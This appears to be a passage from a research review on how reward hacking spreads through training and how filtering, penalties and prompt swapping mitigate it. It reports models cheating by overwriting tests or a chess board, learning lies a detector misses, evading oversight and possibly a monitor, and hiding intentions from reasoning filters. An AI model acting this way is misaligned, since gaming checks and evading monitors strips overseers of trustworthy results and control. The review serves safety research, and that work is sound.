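Turner regarded the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One reader pointed out that this combines two claims. The first is that training on written reasoning makes the model more likely to write similar reasoning, which is clearly true. The second is that training strengthens the internal computation that originally produced the reasoning. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the update favours whatever change makes those words more likely, and that change need not strengthen the original computation.

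### Traits carried by unrelated data

The honest answers could also have influenced the model through details that have nothing to do with tests. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these sequences came to prefer owls too. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a filter for correct formatting removed 23 to 38% of the number data, but the second model still acquired the preference.

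A tendency to hack can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat in a chess game that it could win only by tampering, for example by overwriting the board position. Students trained only on number sequences from this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. The rate was at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from versions of the teacher that had not been made to cheat.

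The chess students learned the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which provide much more information than the text alone. Filtered imitation usually copies only the text. The text can be enough to pass on some traits. For example, a student that copied a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27% to 44% at counting letters. But teaching a student to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name took 50 times as many number sequences when the student saw only the text.

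Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism that could apply to the experiment with honest answers. A system prompt shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes everything the teacher writes. A student trained on that text without the prompt can fit it better by learning the same shift. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher but kept its prompt, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

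Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of parameters added to a fixed model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers about favourite animals with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect requires neither LoRA nor a teacher and student that started from the same parameters.

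Turner and his colleagues argued that the effect of the honest answers wasn't purely subliminal, because it also appeared in models other than GPT-4o-mini, and subliminal learning was thought to require the same underlying model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide enough range. This weakens the evidence from the comparison across models, although the mentions of tests in the reasoning are still a simpler explanation than subliminal learning.

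### Copying answers that game the score

Filtered imitation can teach reward hacking much more directly when the model can game the score used for filtering. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues tested this in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). They used *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of tasks in which the user mentions a crude measure of quality, such as answer length or the presence of certain keywords. For each task, they sampled 50 answers from GPT-4.1-mini and kept the one that scored best on the crude measure. After fine-tuning on these answers, the model became more inclined to game such measures.

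In an earlier experiment, researchers found that the habit can spread to new tasks. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo by expert iteration (repeated filtered imitation) on tasks where hacking earned a high score, and its rate of reward hacking on different tasks rose by a factor of 2.6. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that expert iteration could, in very rare cases, lead GPT-4o-mini to extreme forms of gaming, particularly when the model had reflected on its earlier scores while producing the attempts it was trained on.

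Training a model to copy demonstrations of hacking also changes its behaviour on other tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained to hack on tasks where hacking did little harm also hacked in 78% of tasks where it did serious harm, up from 28%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which would make transfer between them easier.

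The result also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used others more often, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack.

In these experiments, models that imitated answers chosen for a high score or for hacking learned a more general tendency than those particular answers required. This contradicts the idea that imitation is safe because it only copies. Like the other tests of behaviour, these experiments don't establish that the models wanted the score.

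### Exchanging the prompts

If a model can absorb the influence of a prompt that encouraged hacking, even after the prompt is removed, it might also absorb the influence of one that discouraged it. Azarbal and colleagues call their version of this "recontextualization". The model answers under a neutral prompt or one that discourages misbehaviour. The trainer scores the answers as usual, then replaces the prompt with a more permissive one for the update. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt allows or requests the opposite.

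On *School of Reward Hacks*, this reduced gaming to below its original level, although the trainer still selected answers by the same crude measures. Using one prompt for both steps increased gaming, whether the prompt encouraged it, discouraged it or didn't mention it. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better during the update than a description of the specific trick, so a trainer may not have to anticipate every trick.

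Recontextualization also works with a policy gradient. Azarbal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and a reward model based on a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. The reward model learned from examples scored 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The average lie therefore scores 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, less than the truth. But a kind of lie that escapes detection more than two thirds of the time scores higher on average than the truth, and the model can learn to tell such lies. Recontextualized training led to less deception than ordinary training with the same faulty reward.

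Recontextualization works less well than ordinary training when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training lowered the rate of deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualized training lowered it only to 6.0%. Recontextualized models also became somewhat worse at following instructions in some tests. This is understandable, since the trainer had added an instruction to lie to every training prompt, and most of the answers ignored it.

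The method also makes the training data less on-policy, because the model generated its answers under a different prompt from the one used in the update. Azarbal and colleagues saw no resulting loss of performance in the lie-detector task, but they note that the method might become less effective over long training runs.

### Documents that only describe reward hacking

A model can become more inclined to hack without copying any model's answers. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued the pretraining of several Anthropic models on invented documents. One set said that Claude often hacks to maximise reward, and the other said that it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking in general terms without demonstrating it.

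| | Before | After documents about a Claude that hacks | After documents about a Claude that never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model in the series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about getting reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about getting reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In the largest model, the documents about an honest Claude reduced hacking but made reasoning about reward more common. Hu and colleagues think the reasoning increased because some of these documents claimed that following the user's intent is the best way to get reward. A filter that removes hacks might therefore not remove this reasoning.

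More realistic training afterwards eliminated most of the worst behaviour, such as overwriting the tests, but some milder effects remained, and these tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples, while their supervised training used answers from elsewhere. Training on its own samples helps a model keep its old skills, and may also help it keep unwanted tendencies. Filtered imitation of the model's own answers should have the same effect, though Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

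In another experiment, supervised training made reasoning about reward very rare. The researchers then trained the models in a simple environment that encouraged hacking. All of them hacked more, but those previously trained on documents about a hacking Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others. The documents had left a tendency that was hard to detect until later training rewarded it.

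Hu and colleagues used two large sets of documents, around 92 million and 150 million tokens, and call their results preliminary. Documents also don't reliably change how a model interprets its own hacking. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not prevent a model that learned to hack from becoming misaligned in other ways.

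### Dropping hacks during reinforcement learning

Filtering can work well when it accurately identifies the unwanted behaviour. Another group of researchers tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on difficult programming problems. The environment had a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its program. The untrained model almost never did this. When trained without intervention, the model discovered the loophole within about 100 steps and ended up hacking 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it replaced the function even though its program was correct.

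The researchers compared two remedies. Screening drops the attempts that a monitor flags as hacks, so they don't contribute to the update. A penalty keeps them but takes away the reward for passing the tests. With a perfect monitor, screening reduced hacking to 0.9% and the penalty to about zero. Both models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole.

The model still produced some hacks under screening, even though it never trained on a flagged attempt. The monitor counted an attempt as a hack only if the program was wrong, so attempts that replaced the test function but also solved the problem stayed in the training data. These attempts became more common during training, and the habit of replacing the function then carried over to problems the model couldn't solve.

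The effect of dropping hacks also depends on the update method. Filtered imitation makes every kept answer more likely and the dropped ones less likely. In GRPO, the positive and negative weights on the remaining answers sum to zero, so dropping the hacks from the group stops reinforcing hacking but doesn't directly discourage it.

This difference matters more when the monitor is imperfect. In the experiment, an attempt earned 0.5 for correct formatting and 3 for passing the tests. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of hacks and the average reward is 1. With a penalty, a caught hack earns only the 0.5 for formatting, so hacks earn 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. This is below 1, so hacking becomes less likely. Screening excludes the caught hacks, and the rest earn 3.5, well above the average, so hacking becomes more likely.

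A penalty can also fail if the model solves few problems honestly and the average reward falls below 0.8, because the penalised hacks still earn above-average reward and become more common. This seems to have happened in one run. Penalties also reduced programming ability slightly more than screening did at the same accuracy, probably because a mistaken penalty discourages every token in an honest answer.

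In the experiments, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with screening and in only one with a penalty. When a language model served as the monitor, screening failed in two of three runs. In some runs, the model being trained may have learned to evade the monitor, for example by writing longer answers, which the monitor judged less accurately.

One monitor used the model's internal activity instead of its answers. It was right only about 80% of the time during training, but a penalty based on it eliminated hacking. A penalty based on correct labels with 10% reversed left an average hacking rate of 15%. The internal monitor may have detected early signs of hacking that also appeared in attempts that didn't include a completed hack, but this explanation is unconfirmed.

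### What a filter on outcomes can remove

If a filter keeps only some attempts, the share of the kept attempts with a given feature f is

$$P(f \mid \text{kept}) = P(f)\,\frac{P(\text{kept} \mid f)}{P(\text{kept})}$$

This is the same Q/V ratio as for an action, but f can be any feature of the attempt, including a line of reasoning or an effect of the prompt. A feature disappears from the data only if the filter recognises and rejects every attempt that has it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), about 1.2% of the answers in a filtered training set were still hacks.

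In the system prompt example, the filter removed every hack, but the share of answers that thought about passing the tests fell only from 60% to 47%. To bring that share back to the 10% seen without the prompt, about 93% of the attempts with such thoughts would have had to end in a hack. A filter on outcomes removes less of this reasoning when the model more often considers hacking without doing it.

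A trainer can also filter the reasoning, and could have dropped the answers that stated an intention to pass the tests. But repeatedly selecting for innocent reasoning may teach a model to leave its intentions out of the text. Filtering also wouldn't remove a trait carried by details that look unrelated to it, as in the number sequences. To keep out such traits, the trainer has to control how the attempts are produced, including which model writes them and under which prompt.
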